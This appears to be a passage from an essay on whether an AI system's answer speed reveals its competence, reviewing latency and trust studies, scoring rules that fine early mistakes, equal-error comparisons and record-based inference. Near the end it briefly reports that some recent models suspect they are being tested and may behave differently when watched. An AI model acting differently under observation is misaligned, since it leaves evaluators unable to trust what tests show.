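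The main drawback of slow answers is that users may leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies hosting the models made some answers slower than others of the same length. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. This loss matters to an operator, but nothing suggests that it is greater for weak systems, as Spence's condition would require.

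### How people read a machine's delay

People judge a slow answer differently depending on whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants, who judged predictions that had supposedly come quickly or slowly. In one study, they rated the accuracy of sales forecasts on a seven-point scale. A colleague's forecast averaged 4.85 if it was slow and 3.34 if it was fast, while an algorithm's averaged 4.69 if it was slow and 4.91 if it was fast.

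Participants took slowness as a sign of effort by both people and algorithms, but extra effort made a forecast seem better only when the task seemed difficult. About 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. When Efendić and colleagues told people that a particular prediction was very difficult because little information was available, those people generally rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones.

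In another study, the distrust grew as people saw more predictions. Each person saw 12 football predictions from one algorithm, all described as fast or all described as slow. People rated the slow algorithm 0.44 points lower than the fast one after the first prediction and 0.78 points lower after the last. They read phrases such as "after a lengthy period" but did not sit through the delay, and a real delay might have felt different.

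Other evidence points the opposite way. A year earlier, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) had reported the effect described in its title. A pause can also help with chatbots. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked on writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20.

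The same model produced all the replies and the software held them back, so people were crediting the model with thought that had not taken place. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing. Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of delay on ratings of trust. In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), where the chatbot displayed its thinking, participants also took thinking time as a sign of effort. Those who used a chatbot designed to offer expertise did describe more trust in its suggestions.

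How the text appears has the largest effect. When somebody repeated a question on compar:IA, the site randomly showed either a new answer, which unfolded on the screen as the model wrote it, or a stored answer from the same model, which appeared almost at once. The 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% of decisive votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters also called the same texts incorrect more often when they appeared quickly.

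Among answers that appeared gradually, Chen and colleagues found no detectable benefit from taking longer, so this is not evidence that slower is better. Answers that appear all at once may do worse because they look like stock replies or because a single block of text is harder to read, and the study could not separate the two explanations. Either way, votes like these help to rank AI models, so an operator who saves money by showing stored answers all at once could make a model look less competent than it is.

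Different studies varied the description of a delay, the pause before the first word, or the way the text appeared. They also used different tasks, and people may think giving career advice is harder for a chatbot than adding up sales figures. None found a general rule for judging a machine's competence from its speed. No such rule could have worked in Tan and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers assigned the delays at random.

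### Putting a price on early mistakes

Since timing is often easy to change, someone else has to penalize misleading timing. One step, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, is to state the penalty for a mistake in advance, so that a system can set its threshold by Chow's rule. Even an instruction without a penalty can help. When Li and Gu merely added their two sentences about abstaining to the prompt, Qwen3-4B handled 74.8% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47.0%, and its accuracy on answerable ones hardly changed. But a penalty stated in a prompt has no real consequence for anyone unless the system's training or its developer's income depends on the score.

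A scoring rule can penalize mistakes and also reward a system for knowing the answer early, which a penalty alone does not do. The rule gives more points for early right answers and deducts more for early wrong ones, as some quizbowl contests do in part. Suppose a right answer earns 15 points early and 10 points late. A strong system would be right 90% of the time if it answered early and 95% if it waited. A weak system would be right 60% of the time if it answered early and 80% if it waited. The table gives the average score per question, first with no penalties and then with penalties of 15 points for an early mistake and 10 for a late one.

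| System | Early, no fines | Late, no fines | Early, with fines | Late, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13.5 | 9.5 | 12 | 9 |
| Weak | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The fines separate the two systems, as the earlier bonuses for speed did. Both systems would do best to answer early if there were no fines, but the fines make it better for the weak one to wait.

The rule does not make every early answer a sign of competence. If p is the chance of being right now and q the chance after waiting, answering early is better when 15(2p − 1) exceeds 10(2q − 1), or

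p > (4q + 1)/6

A system that expects to reach 80% by waiting should therefore answer early only if it is more than 70% sure. A system that is 60% sure and would reach only 62% by waiting has a threshold of 58%, so it should answer early because waiting would barely improve its accuracy. An overconfident system may also answer early, when it should wait. In both cases the score is a better guide to competence than the timing, since a system that is right 60% of the time earns 3 points per question by answering early, while the strong system earns 12. Scoring still requires someone who knows the right answers.

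### Equal thresholds and past records

Testers can also hold caution constant when they compare systems, but giving every system the same instruction is not enough to do this. When Zhao and colleagues told their models to answer only when sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped that instruction for those two. Their remaining comparisons between models therefore mix differences in knowledge with differences in how the instructions were worded.

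A better method is to adjust the systems until they all make mistakes at the same rate, say on 5% of the practice questions they answer. The tester can then compare how many questions each system answers and how soon. A weak system may reach 5% only by declining nearly everything, which the comparison would reveal. The method requires control over the systems' settings, and the error rates may differ again on new kinds of questions. It also doesn't correct for writing habits, so a system that pads its traces would still look slow if the tester counted tokens.

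A user who cannot adjust anything can look at the record of a system's early answers. Suppose a strong system gets 90% of its early answers right and a weak one 60%. Each right early answer then multiplies the odds that the system is strong by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After nine right and one wrong, the odds have risen by a factor of 9.6. If the system was equally likely to be strong or weak at the start, the chance that it is strong is now 91%. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the questions are equally hard for both kinds of system.)

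The record should come from ordinary use where possible, because timing measured in a test may not carry over. Some recent models often suspect that a task is a test, and they may behave differently when watched, like the buyers who decided faster when sellers could see their timing.

A record also applies only to the version and settings that produced it. If the developer retrains the model to be brief, the host changes its effort setting, or the interface starts to show stored answers, the link between timing and accuracy may no longer hold. The product may keep its name through these changes, so a user could keep relying on a record of a different system.
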